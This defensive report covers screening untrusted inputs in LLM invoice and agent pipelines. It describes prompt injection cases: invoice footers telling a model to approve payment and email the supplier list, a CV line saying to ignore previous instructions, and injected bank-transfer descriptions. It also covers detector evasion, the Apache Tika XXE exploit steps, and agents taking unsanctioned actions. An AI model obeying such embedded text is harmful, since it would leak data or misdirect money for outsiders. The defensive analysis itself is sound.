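# Screening untrusted inputs in LLM-based document processing and agent pipelines

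## How document pipelines work and what an untrusted document can do

A document pipeline is the series of programs and models that process a document, from its arrival at an organisation to the last action taken as a result. Companies use these pipelines for invoices, job applications, insurance claims and contracts. For a long time, the software mainly handled forms with predefined layouts, and clerks read the other documents and typed in their contents. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text, now do much of that reading. In some companies they also act on what they read by updating a supplier's record, answering an email or preparing a payment.

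Most of the files and text that enter such a pipeline are untrusted input, meaning that someone the organisation has no reason to trust could have written or altered them. Even an invoice from a printing firm that the company has paid for ten years is untrusted, because a criminal may have taken over the firm's mailbox.

### Seven stages of an invoice

Suppose the printing firm emails a PDF invoice for €4,200. Microsoft sells an add-on that handles such invoices in its accounting system, Business Central, and Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes the process in enough detail to trace the invoice through it. Other products order the steps differently or automate more of them, but most have some version of the same seven stages.

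At intake, a message has arrived in a mailbox, but no ordinary program or model has read its attachment. The intake software needs only the sender, the subject, and the attachment's name and size. It stores a copy of the message, records its arrival, and can hold the file or let it through. Microsoft's agent picks up unread mail, creates one record for each attached PDF, and skips any email with more than ten attachments. Microsoft also recommends an internal mailbox that suppliers never see, so that employees forward the invoices and check them for fraud before the software processes them.

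Next, a program called a parser opens the file and works out what is in it. A PDF can contain stored characters (the text layer), fonts, pictures, and sometimes scripts and other files. The parser reads bytes that the sender chose and produces text and page images for the later stages. It has the permissions of the account it runs under, which may include reading other files and accessing the network.

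Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of a page into text. A scanned invoice needs it because a plain scan has no text layer. Microsoft's agent sends each PDF to an OCR service, which extracts text, amounts, dates, line items and supplier details, according to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*. OCR cannot make payments, but the later stages treat its output as the content of the invoice, including any misread digits and any words that no person could see on the page.

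The pipeline then stores the file with its text and indexes both so that people and models can find them later. (Microsoft's agent opens the record before OCR and adds the result afterwards.) This step doesn't act on the invoice, but the stored text can still have an effect later, because a model answering a question about printing costs next spring may retrieve and read it.

A language model usually first reads the invoice during field extraction. The model receives the extracted text together with the company's own instructions and produces named fields such as supplier, invoice number, amount, due date and bank account. Microsoft's software looks for the supplier by official registration number and by similar name and address. Where exact matching fails, it uses an AI search through the supplier list and past transactions. It then proposes a ledger account for each line. From this point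 on, the accounting system works with whatever these fields contain.

Payment preparation uses the fields and the supplier's record to produce a payable invoice, then a payment that waits for release. Microsoft's agent stops at drafting a purchase invoice, which a person must approve before it becomes a real one. If the agent creates a record for an unknown supplier, the record stays blocked until staff unblock it, usually after someone has phoned the supplier's finance department. The product does not match invoices to purchase orders or look for anomalies, so the reviewer has to notice a bill for brochures that nobody ordered.

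The last stage is carried out by an agent, a language model that can use tools, such as sending email or making payments, and can do anything those tools can do. A tool call is the agent's request to run a tool with given values, such as an amount and an account number for a payment. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent works in a loop. The model receives instructions from its developer and its user and generates a tool call. Other software executes the call, and the result goes back into the same working text, from which the model generates the next call.

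A model can start choosing actions well before the seventh stage. Microsoft's agent moves through the pages of the accounting program much as an employee would, selecting buttons and entering data, with a model deciding each step. An administrator's permissions limit what the agent can access, and Microsoft limits it to drafts. But some steps in the flow are due to become optional, so the amount of human review in such a product is a setting that can change.

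### Three dangers in one PDF

The printing firm's invoice can do harm in three ways that need quite different checks.

An untrusted document can carry a file exploit, which attacks the software that opens it. For example, a PDF may contain a logo whose header gives a smaller size than the image really has. A parser that doesn't check the size sets aside too little memory, copies in the whole image and overwrites adjacent memory, which is called a buffer overflow. If the attacker has chosen the surplus bytes well, the computer runs them as a program. The visible page may be blank or show a normal invoice.

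An untrusted document can carry an embedded instruction, which is text that tries to make a model do something its user did not ask for. For example, a line under an invoice's payment details might tell the model to approve the invoice at once and email the supplier list to an outside address. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, typing into the ordinary interface. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the indirect form, in which the user is honest and the attacker plants the instruction in material that the system will consult while serving that user, so a source with no authority over the system ends up steering it. Wang and colleagues add a supply-chain form, in which the hostile text sits in a retrieval database or in a model's training data. Usage is not quite settled. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and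 colleagues, 2026) counts a document that the user attaches as direct injection. For a supplier's invoice, "indirect" is the more useful name, because an outsider wrote the words even if the user attached the file.

An attacker can disguise a prompt injection as part of an ordinary invoice. Zhang and colleagues paid seven experts for 144 hours of attacks on agents doing simulated banking tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. One recurring strategy was a short, plausible invoice with the attacker's request added at the bottom and no role-play or fake system message. For one pairing of user task and attacker's goal, it worked against all four models the experts targeted. It also worked in four pairings against Claude Opus 4.7, where more elaborate attempts to sound authoritative often failed. The likely reason is that a request at the bottom of an invoice looks like the normal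 next step in processing it, though the researchers don't offer a general explanation.

Embedded instructions also appear outside the laboratory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) found them on live web pages, some aimed at customer-support agents and hiring systems. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text telling AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments.

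The remaining danger is a false statement in the document. A PDF invoice can be well formed and contain no instructions to a model, but list a criminal's bank account under "payment details". OCR reads the account number correctly, the model copies it into the right field, and the company pays the criminal. This is the oldest of the three dangers and probably the most expensive. In business email compromise, criminals pose by email as a supplier or a manager to redirect money. IC3, the FBI's internet crime reporting centre, puts 2025 losses from this fraud at $3 billion, second only to investment fraud among its crime types. That total covers more than altered invoices and excludes unreported losses.

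A document can carry any one of these without the others. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe sending €0.02 to an account at the bank Bunq with an instruction in the transfer's description field. When the account holder asked the bank's AI assistant for recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could become the channel for a tailored phishing message. The attack involved no malware, or even a file for a virus scanner to check. A blank PDF can carry an exploit but no instruction, and an invoice with nothing wrong except its account number has neither. A document can also combine them. In *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, Mascellino (2026) describes real messages, found by the security firm Barracuda, that try to both deceive the person and manipulate that person's AI assistant.

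Embedded instructions are harder to separate from false statements than file exploits are from either. "Please pay to our new account below" is both a request and a claim. A workable test is to suppose that the sentence is true. If the printing firm really has changed banks, paying the new account is right, so the company needs to check whether it has. Following an instruction to email the supplier list would be wrong even if everything else on the page were true, because a supplier has no say over that list. Since some requests are legitimate and every invoice makes one, a pipeline cannot simply tell its model to disregard whatever a document asks. Wang and colleagues found that many defences score well on existing tests by suppressing outside content, then fail on tasks that, like reading an invoice, require the agent to act on what it reads.

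### Why a model does not keep orders apart from data

SQL injection is the best-known earlier case of software confusing data with commands, and it has a fix. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose suppliers can type an invoice number into a web page to see whether the company has paid. A badly written program pastes whatever they type into an SQL command that looks up the invoice. If a supplier types 1047, the program looks up that invoice. An attacker can type 1047, then a punctuation mark that closes the value, then a second command that deletes all the invoices. The database receives this as one string of text and carries out both commands. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* explains that attackers have used SQL injection to steal data, destroy it or knock services out.

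Parameterised queries prevent this attack. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the typed text, which it supplies separately. The database treats that text only as a value, never as part of the command, so it searches for an invoice whose number matches the attacker's text and finds none.

Prompt injection looks like the same problem as SQL injection because in both, data becomes a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), imagines recruiters who instruct a model to score whether a CV meets their requirements, then append each candidate's CV. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

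But nobody has found an equivalent of the marked gap for language models. A language model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one run of text and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all of it. Developers put labels between the parts, but the labels are also text, and Wang and colleagues note that untrusted input can imitate trusted input. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. He suggests treating the model as a "confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can manipulate into using its powers on the outsider's behalf.

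Training seems to make models more vulnerable to attack at first. A newly trained "base" model only continues text, so developers make it useful by training it further on instructions paired with good responses. Zhang and colleagues compared four open models before and after that step. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that made the model do what the attacker wanted, rose from 2.4% to 69.0% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 14.3% to 90.5% for InternVL3.5-1B. For the larger InternVL3.5-38B, it rose only from 50.0% to 57.1%. The versions differ in everything their developers did after the base stage, so the comparison is only suggestive.

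In a second experiment, the same group gave six models two conflicting instructions at once, one as text and one as words in a picture. The models could follow either instruction alone, but when given both, they followed the text between 2 and 300 times as often. Both instructions were framed with equal authority, so the preference came from the format.

Developers have since had real success training models to resist prompt injection. On a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). With a single attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 calls that later model the company's most robust yet on this kind of test.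 The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios when Opus 5 worked as a browser agent.

How well such numbers apply to an invoice mailbox depends on the attacker and the model. Zhang and colleagues first ran seven fixed attacks on AgentDojo, which succeeded 0.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.7 and 1.5% against the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. They then pooled attacks that software and human experts had refined by trial and error, and counted a banking case as a success for the attacker if any of them worked. The rates rose to 14.3% for Opus and 97.6% for Haiku. A company that picks a small, cheap model to read thousands of invoices may therefore get much less protection than the headline results suggest. The best models are now hard to confuse, but 129 scenarios without a successful attack do not prove that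 none could succeed, and David C's doubt about a complete fix still stands.

### Detecting, transforming, confining

Pipelines can't rely on the parser or the model to protect itself, so they add screening, which examines or alters untrusted input to control whether, and in what form, it reaches the next stage. Screening takes three forms.

Detection means looking for hostile content and flagging or rejecting the document if any is found. A virus scanner does this for file exploits, and a classifier can do it for embedded instructions by looking for suspicious wording. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

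Transforming changes a document whether or not anyone suspects it. Software can rebuild a PDF from images of its pages, which removes scripts and malformed parts. DataFilter, one of the defences that Zhang and colleagues tested, rewrites text to remove injected instructions. Zhang and colleagues' own method converts untrusted text to an image before the model reads it, using the preference for text described above. This doesn't help with a scanned invoice, because the attacker's words are already in an image.

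Confining lets the material in but limits what it can cause. For example, the parser runs on an isolated machine with no network, and the model that reads supplier mail has no payment tool. David C puts the most emphasis on this approach, using fixed rules outside the model, and cites the principle, from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing information from some party should have only that party's privileges. The printing firm cannot release payments from its customer's account, so a model that has just read the firm's invoice should not be able to either.

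A document with a false bank account number passes both a virus scan and a search for embedded instructions because it contains neither malicious code nor instructions. Restricting what the pipeline can do still helps, for instance by holding every payment to a new account until someone has confirmed it.

Each danger first does harm at a different stage, and a check after that stage is too late to prevent the harm. The table applies to pipelines where intake software does not open attachments to preview them and a conventional program does the OCR. If a language model does the OCR, embedded instructions can first do harm at that stage.

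| Stage | File exploit | Embedded instruction | False statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | No harm while the file stays unopened | No harm: no model has read it | No harm: nobody has relied on it |
| File parsing | **First harm:** the parser may run the attacker's code | Passes through as ordinary text | Passes through as ordinary text |
| OCR | Further chance, when software decodes the page images | Becomes text that a model can read | OCR reproduces it accurately |
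| Storage and indexing | Further chance, when preview or indexing software reopens the file | Lies in wait for any model that retrieves it | Joins the company's own records |
| Field extraction | Little new risk if the model receives only text | **First harm:** the model may fill in fields as the attacker wishes | The model copies the wrong account into the right field |
| Payment preparation | Little new risk | Corrupted fields shape the payment | **First harm:** the payment names the criminal's account |
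| Agent action | Little new risk unless a tool opens the file | Greatest reach: the agent may send data or money | The money leaves |

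## Why screen early, and what the order of checks changes

The case for screening at intake is much stronger for some threats than for others, because a file exploit can do harm as soon as a parser opens the file, while a false account number does no harm until the payment goes out.

### The argument for screening at intake

The argument has four premises:

1. A document can affect whatever reads it.
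2. Reading a document creates copies of it and records derived from it.
3. Converting a document can destroy evidence of an attack.
4. Some later effects are irreversible.

The conclusion is that some check must come before any ordinary program or model reads the document.

A document can affect the parser or model that reads it, though not every document affects every reader. A false account number, for example, does nothing to a parser. A security scanner can also be affected, because it has to read a file to examine it. Everfox, which sells security software, warns that a thorough PDF checker becomes complex and may contain a flaw in how it handles unusual or invalid data. A pipeline therefore can't require every file to be checked before anything reads it.

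The solution is to limit what an attacker can gain by compromising the first program that reads the file. Some intake checks use only the sender, the file size and a hash of the bytes, so they never interpret the contents. Checks that do interpret the contents can run on an isolated machine with no network connection or company data. An attacker who takes over that machine gains very little, but can still make the scanner report a hostile file as clean.

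By the end of field extraction, the printing firm's invoice exists as an email attachment, a stored PDF, page images, OCR text, index entries and a set of fields, and probably in last night's backup. If a check rejects the file then, someone has to find all of these copies. A pipeline can make this manageable by attaching a provenance label to each piece of data, showing where it came from and how far to trust it. Labels help less once other software has acted on the data. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an imagined procurement agent whose outputs other agents come to trust implicitly. Deleting a bad record doesn't reverse the decisions those agents have already based on it.

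The risk of losing evidence is a reason to screen a file before converting it only if the company doesn't keep the original. Rebuilding a PDF from page images can discard the hidden text that would have proved an attack, but it is also a useful defence. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, notes in its security manual that converting a file to another format can make malicious content harmless. A company can convert files and still preserve the evidence by keeping the untouched original in quarantine, where no later stage can read it until someone has cleared it.

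Irreversible effects by themselves are a reason to check before the payment, but not necessarily at intake. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend building in ways to reverse what an agent has done. A clerk can delete a draft invoice, but nobody can recall a supplier list that has gone to an outside address. Irreversible effects are also a reason to check at intake when parsing itself can cause them. An exploit that takes over a parser with network access may send out data within seconds, before any later check starts.

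A check for file exploits must come before an ordinary parser opens the file. A check for embedded instructions must come before a model reads the text, so it can wait until OCR is finished unless a model does the OCR or sorts the incoming mail. The argument for screening early gives no reason to check for false statements at intake.

One early check may not be enough, because any check will miss some hostile files, and an intake check can't examine text or fields that later stages produce.

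### Two objections

One objection to screening at intake is that the software has no information about the task a document will serve. A request for payment is normal in an invoice but would be very odd in a job application. A security consultant's report may quote a prompt injection word for word, which is harmless if an employee reads it but risky if an agent with access to email summarises it. A strict intake check would block the report, but a lenient one would let through the same words from an attacker.

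This objection doesn't apply to screening for file exploits, because an image built to overflow a parser's memory is hostile whatever the file is for. The objection is valid for text, and a company can only partly address it at intake, for example by using separate mailboxes for invoices and job applications. The company therefore needs to make a second decision once the task is known. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly warn that if a system evaluates permissions only at start-up, an attacker can later exploit a stale decision to allow something. Clearance at intake should only allow the next stage to open the file. It shouldn't authorize every later use, since both the document and its use may have changed by then.

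The other objection comes from the NCSC's own advice, in which David C ranks fixed limits on a system's actions above keeping malicious content away from the model. At worst, an attacker who manipulates a model can do anything the model's tools allow. He tells readers to beware of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection, and adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. On this view, money for intake detectors might be better spent on restricting the agent.

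This ranking is sound for embedded instructions. A model with no payment tool can't make a payment, however an attacker words the request, while a detector's score reflects only the attacks it was tested on. But limits on an agent don't stop an exploit from taking over the parser before those limits apply. They also still allow the actions the agent needs for its work. A model that extracts fields has to be able to write an account number, so an embedded instruction can still make it write the wrong one.

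In guidance published in May 2026, the NCSC and five other agencies still recommend validating every input to an agent and adding prompt injection filters. They describe these controls as a partial mitigation, and they also want strict limits on permissions, as well as security controls wherever information enters or leaves the system. According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, the NCSC also recommends a sequence of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves between zones with different levels of trust. The cross-domain guidance is partly intended for document import, but it is written for organisations that expect targeted attacks with serious consequences, and many invoice departments do not expect such attacks.

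The NCSC's most recent advice again emphasizes limiting what agents can do. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes interim guidance from August 2026, published after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. The NCSC wants higher-risk agents to run in sandboxes with restricted network access and credentials, under human oversight, and wants operators to be able to halt them immediately. It warns against relying solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework. Together, these documents support both screening inputs and limiting actions, with more emphasis on limiting actions.

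### How many hostile files reach each stage

An invented example shows the benefit of checking early. Suppose a company receives 10,000 files in a month, and 100 of them are hostile. It has one check with a recall of 90%, meaning the check catches 90% of hostile files. Assume for now that the check works equally well in any position and stops every file it catches. The table gives the number of hostile files that reach each stage for three positions of the check. "Just before payment" means after the payment has been prepared but before an agent releases it.

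| Stage | Check at intake | Check after storage | Check just before payment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| File parsing | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| OCR | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Storage and indexing | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Field extraction | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Payment preparation | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Agent action | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Ten hostile files reach the last stage in every column, so a company that counted only bad payments would see no difference between the three designs. The column totals show that stages handle a hostile file 60 times with the check at intake, 330 times with the check after storage and 510 times with the check just before payment.

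How much this matters depends on what the 100 files contain. If they are file exploits, the parser faces 100 attacks instead of 10, and the bottom row is no longer reliable, because a successful exploit may steal data or tamper with other files before the late check runs. If they contain embedded instructions, the field-extraction model reads ten whether the check runs at intake or just after storage, but checking after storage leaves 90 more hostile texts there, where another model may read them unless the company removes them. If the files contain false account numbers, only the payment matters, so the three positions are equally good in this simple count.

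The ten files that get through aren't necessarily the weakest attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that attacks missed by two production prompt-injection detectors succeeded 39% to 44% of the time, about as often as the attacks they caught.

The assumption of equal recall is unrealistic because checks at different stages have different data. A check at intake has the original file but no OCR text, while a check before payment has the extracted fields and can compare them with the supplier's record. Suppose a check would catch 95% of embedded instructions after OCR but only 90% at intake. Moving it later would halve the number reaching the model, from ten to five per 100, without adding risk to the parser, which embedded instructions don't harm. The same gain wouldn't justify moving a check for file exploits, which could attack the parser before the check ran.

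### When order changes what gets through

Most pipelines have several checks. If they all examine the same unchanged file and do nothing except return a verdict, their order cannot change which files finally pass. Write F₁(x) = 1 if the first check accepts file x and 0 if it rejects it, and likewise for the others. The file passes only if

F₁(x) × F₂(x) × … × Fₙ(x) = 1,

and a product is the same in any order. A single rejection makes it zero wherever that check sits in the line.

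*Adaptive Ordering of Pipelined Stream Filters* (Babu, Motwani and colleagues, 2004) studies filters for continuous data such as network traffic. One small example sends eight items through four filters. The same items survive each time, but the filters need 20, 18 or 16 lookups depending on their order. In a document pipeline, the order also determines which program handles hostile files first.

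The result no longer holds if something alters the file between checks. Suppose one program searches the text layer for hidden characters and another rebuilds the PDF from page images. If the search runs first, it finds the hidden text and rejects the file. If the rebuild runs first, the search finds no text layer and the file passes. The rebuild probably removes the hidden text, but nobody learns of the attack. Alterations can also expose hostile content, as when OCR converts a photographed instruction into text that a text detector can check.

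The order of checks also matters if a stage between them acts on the document. Suppose a model reads each invoice that passes the first check and emails the supplier a reply, and the second check, for embedded instructions, runs after that. The pipeline may accept the same invoices as it would if both checks came first, but an invoice that the second check rejects may already have influenced an email.

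A check that keeps a history of earlier inputs is a less obvious exception. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a detector that tracks suspicious activity from each source. In one test, ten inputs that each fell just short of the detector's threshold made it block a later input that it would otherwise have let through. If another check had rejected those ten first, the detector would not have counted them, and the later input might have passed. A check like this should therefore receive a record of every attempt, including those that other checks reject.

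### The cheapest order

Where order can't affect the outcome, a company can choose it by cost. Take two checks, A and B, whose rejections are independent, meaning that a rejection by one tells you nothing about whether the other would reject the same file. They cost c_A and c_B per file and reject a file with probability q_A and q_B. Every file goes through the first check, but only those that pass go on to the second. The expected cost per file is

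- A first: c_A + (1 − q_A) × c_B
- B first: c_B + (1 − q_B) × c_A

Subtracting one from the other shows that running A first has the lower expected cost exactly when c_A/q_A is smaller than c_B/q_B. Swapping neighbouring checks until no swap lowers the expected cost extends this to any number of checks, so the best order is ascending by cost divided by rejection probability.

Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, credits the rule to a 1972 paper by R. Butterworth on testing equipment for faults. Hellerstein and Stonebraker, in *Predicate Migration* (1993), apply an equivalent rule to database searches and trace it to W. E. Smith's 1956 work on job scheduling. They sort conditions in ascending order of (selectivity − 1)/cost, where selectivity is the share of records that pass. Selectivity minus one is the negative of the rejection probability, so the order is the same. In their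 demonstration, a search through satellite maps took more than 20 minutes when a slow image analysis ran before the quick conditions, and about three seconds when it ran after them.

Reordering the checks won't save as much for an invoice mailbox. Most of the maps failed a condition that was quick to test, so the database could skip the slow analysis for nearly all of them. Most invoices are harmless, so they go through every check whatever the order. If the checks together reject 2% of files, reordering them can save at most 2% of the total processing time.

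### When safety overrides cost

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a virus scan costs 1 cent per file and rejects 1% of files, a ratio of 100. A model that weeds out brochures and other attachments that aren't invoices costs 3 cents and rejects 10%, a ratio of 30. The cost rule puts the model first, at an average of 3.90 cents per file, compared with 3.97 cents if the virus scan goes first. This saves €7 over 10,000 files. But the pipeline has to parse each PDF before the model can read it, so this order would expose the parser to every exploit in the mailbox, a risk not worth taking to save €7.

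The same conflict occurs in real database software. *Rules and Privileges*, in PostgreSQL's documentation, gives the example of a phone list that hides every number beginning with 412. A user who may see only the filtered list writes a function that prints each row it receives, and declares that it takes almost no computing time. The query planner uses this declaration without checking it and runs the function before the privacy filter. The search returns the right rows, but by then the function has printed all the private numbers.

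Database owners can prevent this with a setting called security_barrier, which makes the privacy filter run first. This can make searches much slower because, according to the documentation, "the fastest possible plan must be rejected if it may compromise security." The query planner can still move functions that reveal nothing about the data they receive. Designers of a document pipeline can follow the same policy by first fixing the position of any check that protects a later reader, then sorting the remaining checks by how much computation they need.

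The cost rule still helps when a check's position is fixed. Hellerstein and Stonebraker use a result by Monma and Sidney for cases where one test must precede another that has a better ratio. The cheapest order then puts no freely movable test between the two, so one can treat them as a single test. In the invoice example, the virus scan and the model together cost 3.97 cents and reject 10.9% of files, a ratio of about 36. A file-size check with a ratio of 20 would go before the pair, and a safe check with a ratio of 50 would go after it.

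The simple rule also assumes that checks reject items independently, which is often wrong. If two checks look for similar things, the second rejects far fewer items than it would alone. Ünlüyurt reports that finding the order with the lowest expected running time is NP-complete when results depend on one another, so nobody knows a method that stays fast as the number of checks grows. Babu and colleagues approximate the best order by starting with the check that has the highest rejection rate for its running time, then choosing each later check by its rejection rate on the items that the earlier ones let through. The resulting running time is within a small constant factor of the best possible. A company with five checks can compare all 120 orders if it has measured how the checks overlap.

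### Two checks that miss the same files

Overlap matters more for safety than for cost. In the example of 100 hostile files, suppose the company adds a second check that also catches 90%. If the two checks miss files independently, the second catches nine of the ten that remain, leaving 1 hostile file in 100. If both checks miss the same ten files, the second catches none of them and 10 remain. The general formula is

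survivors = 100 × (share the first check misses) × (share of those that the second also misses).

Vendors usually publish the share of all hostile files that their product misses. A company that runs the product after another check needs to know the share it misses among hostile files that already got past that check, but that number is rarely available.

A second check adds false alarms even if it catches nothing new. If each check wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 harmless files, one check holds up 99 of them and two can hold up as many as 198.

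*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) multiplies miss rates to estimate what gets past several layers, then explains where the calculation goes wrong. If the layers use the same model family, text that fools a model may also fool a judge model from the same provider. Similarly, if one classifier can't interpret Telugu written in another alphabet, the next may not be able to either. If ten of the 100 hostile invoices contain such text and both checks handle only English, each check could catch the other 90 and have 90% recall, but the two together would still catch only 90%.

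*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) traces this problem back to Knight and Leveson's work on multi-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program in the hope that the versions won't share faults. Knight and Leveson found that the versions did not fail independently. Researchers have since found correlated errors in language models from different vendors too. The paper also cites a test in which three judge models had accuracies between 83.6% and 85.2%. A buyer can't tell from these scores whether the three models make the same mistakes.

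It is harder to explain why checks fail together than to show that they do. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compares defences against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. Two of the defences were probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and both read the same network. Their failures had a correlation of 0.646, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they always fail together. That was the highest figure for any pair, but only 0.026 above the study's baseline, so the probes' common design seems to explain little of the overlap. Some attacks may be hard for every defence, in which case adding a check with a different design will help less than a company might hope.

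Combining detectors of different designs can still help. Munirathinam tested an open-source detector on 50 artificial business documents, 30 of which contained reworded embedded instructions. A component that looks for changes in writing style caught none of the 30, while a combination of three components caught 22. In another test, 20 attacks built to evade the style component all got past it, but the full set of detectors caught all 20. Both tests were small and run by the tool's own developer, and the 20 attacks exploited a weakness in only one component.

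An adaptive attacker, who changes the attack after seeing whether earlier attempts worked, can design it to get past all the checks. After finding one invoice that passes both checks, the attacker can make the next hundred variations on it. Neither the 1 nor the 10 in the example would then be a good estimate, because both are based on the 90% figure, which was measured on a different mixture of attacks.

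A company can at least measure how much its checks overlap on the files it sees. A pipeline normally stops at the first rejection, so nobody learns whether the later checks would also have rejected the file. Babu and colleagues take a random sample of rejected items and run the remaining filters on them anyway. A document pipeline could do the same inside quarantine. This shows which checks catch the same files, but it misses hostile files that every check accepts. To count those, the company needs a test set of files it already knows to be hostile.

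### When a check gives no answer

A scanner may crash, time out on an enormous file, or be unable to open a password-protected PDF. The company has to decide in advance what the pipeline does when a check breaks or is inconclusive. The pipeline can either fail closed (stop the document) or fail open (let it through).

If a pipeline fails open, letting files through when a scan doesn't finish, an attacker who can't disguise an exploit can put it in a file that makes the scanner time out. The GCSB requires New Zealand agencies to block content that fails validation on systems classified Confidential or above, and recommends the same for all other systems. A company that adopts such a rule should state that "no result" counts as a failure, or its software may treat a crashed scan as a clean one.

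Failing closed delays harmless files. Suppose that in the month of 10,000 files the check catches 90 hostile files, wrongly flags 99 harmless ones and gives no verdict on another 100 harmless ones. Quarantine then holds 289 files, about two-thirds of them harmless. At six minutes each, a reviewer needs almost 29 hours to check them. A weekend in quarantine makes little difference to a €4,200 invoice due in 30 days. But if the printing firm offers a 2% discount for prompt payment and the delay makes the company miss it, the company loses €84.

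Outages cause longer queues. Ten thousand files a month is roughly 60 per working hour, so a four-hour outage leaves about 240 files waiting. An attacker can also create a queue by sending hundreds of files that are slow to process. Time limits and a cap on files per sender reduce the damage, and a spare scanner helps with ordinary breakdowns. Failing open whenever the queue grows too long would be a mistake, because an attacker could then turn off the check by sending a flood of slow files.

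The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. But if the reviewer double-clicks a quarantined PDF, the first ordinary program to open it is the viewer on their own computer. It is safer to show them an image of the page rendered on an isolated machine. If that machine can't open the file either, the reviewer can phone the supplier on a number already on record and ask for another copy.

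A pipeline that fails closed can still allow some work to continue. The same agencies also recommend designing systems so that some functions continue when others fail. If the detector for embedded instructions is down but the virus scanner is working, a clerk can read the invoice and type in the fields, since this doesn't require a model to process it. If the virus scanner is down, the file should stay unopened.

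## Checking the file before ordinary software opens it

To open a PDF, a program sets aside memory based on sizes given in the file, unpacks compressed parts and follows references from one part to another. Each step relies on assumptions about the file, and attackers look for an assumption the programmers forgot to check.

In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design*, which draws on the US defence agency DARPA's SafeDocs research programme, Bratus points out that software has to decode a message before it can find and verify the sender's credentials. Checking the sender therefore doesn't protect against flaws in the decoding, which anyone who can send a message could exploit. For an invoice mailbox, that means anyone who knows the address.

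### The Apache Tika flaw

Apache Tika is a free toolkit that extracts text and metadata from almost any kind of file. Security Affairs' *Maximum-severity XXE vulnerability discovered in Apache Tika* lists search indexes, document ingestion pipelines and compliance tools among Tika's common uses. In the invoice pipeline, Tika could open the printing firm's PDF and pass the text to the field-extraction model.

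In December 2025, Allison (2025), in *CVE-2025-66516*, announced a critical flaw in Tika on behalf of the Apache project. Attackers exploit it through XFA, an older way of storing a fillable form inside a PDF. XFA keeps the form's data in XML, a text format that labels data with tags. An XML file can define abbreviations, called entities, which the parser replaces with longer text. The longer text of an external entity is somewhere else, and the XML file gives only its address. The attack takes four steps:

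1. The attacker writes a form that defines an external entity, with the address of a file on the server or of a page on a network.
2. The attacker puts the form in a PDF and emails it as an invoice.
3. Tika opens the PDF, finds the form and starts to process its XML.
4. The XML parser fetches whatever is at the address and inserts it in the form's text.

BeyondMachines' *Critical XXE vulnerability reported in Apache Tika exploitable via malicious PDFs* gives an example where the address points to /etc/passwd, the file where Unix systems list user accounts. Tika then returns that file's contents as if they were part of the PDF. This is most useful to an attacker when a website shows people the text of whatever they upload. A supplier who emails an invoice doesn't normally get its text back, so an attacker using that route would probably use a network address instead. Tika runs inside the company's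 network and may be able to reach internal servers that outsiders can't.

In this attack, the XML parser follows external references, which the XML standard allows. NVD's *CVE-2025-66516 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, classes the weakness as a failure to restrict those references. Tika is written in Java, which prevents most memory errors, but Java didn't prevent this attack because the attack doesn't overflow memory.

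The flaw affected versions 1.13 to 3.2.1 of tika-core, the toolkit's central package, and versions 2.0.0 to 3.2.1 of the separate PDF module. An earlier notice, CVE-2025-54988, had named only the PDF module because the hostile form enters there, but the faulty code and its fix were in tika-core. Developers who updated the PDF module but left tika-core below version 3.2.2 were still vulnerable. The earlier notice also omitted tika-parsers, the package that contained the PDF parser in the 1.x releases. Many companies use tools that compare their installed packages with lists of known flaws, and a tool working from the earlier notice would have missed both cases.

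OSV's *CVE-2025-66516* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. MITRE's *CVE-2025-66516* (2025) shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the flaw's technical impact as total but recorded only a proof of concept, which is weaker evidence of danger than known attacks would be.

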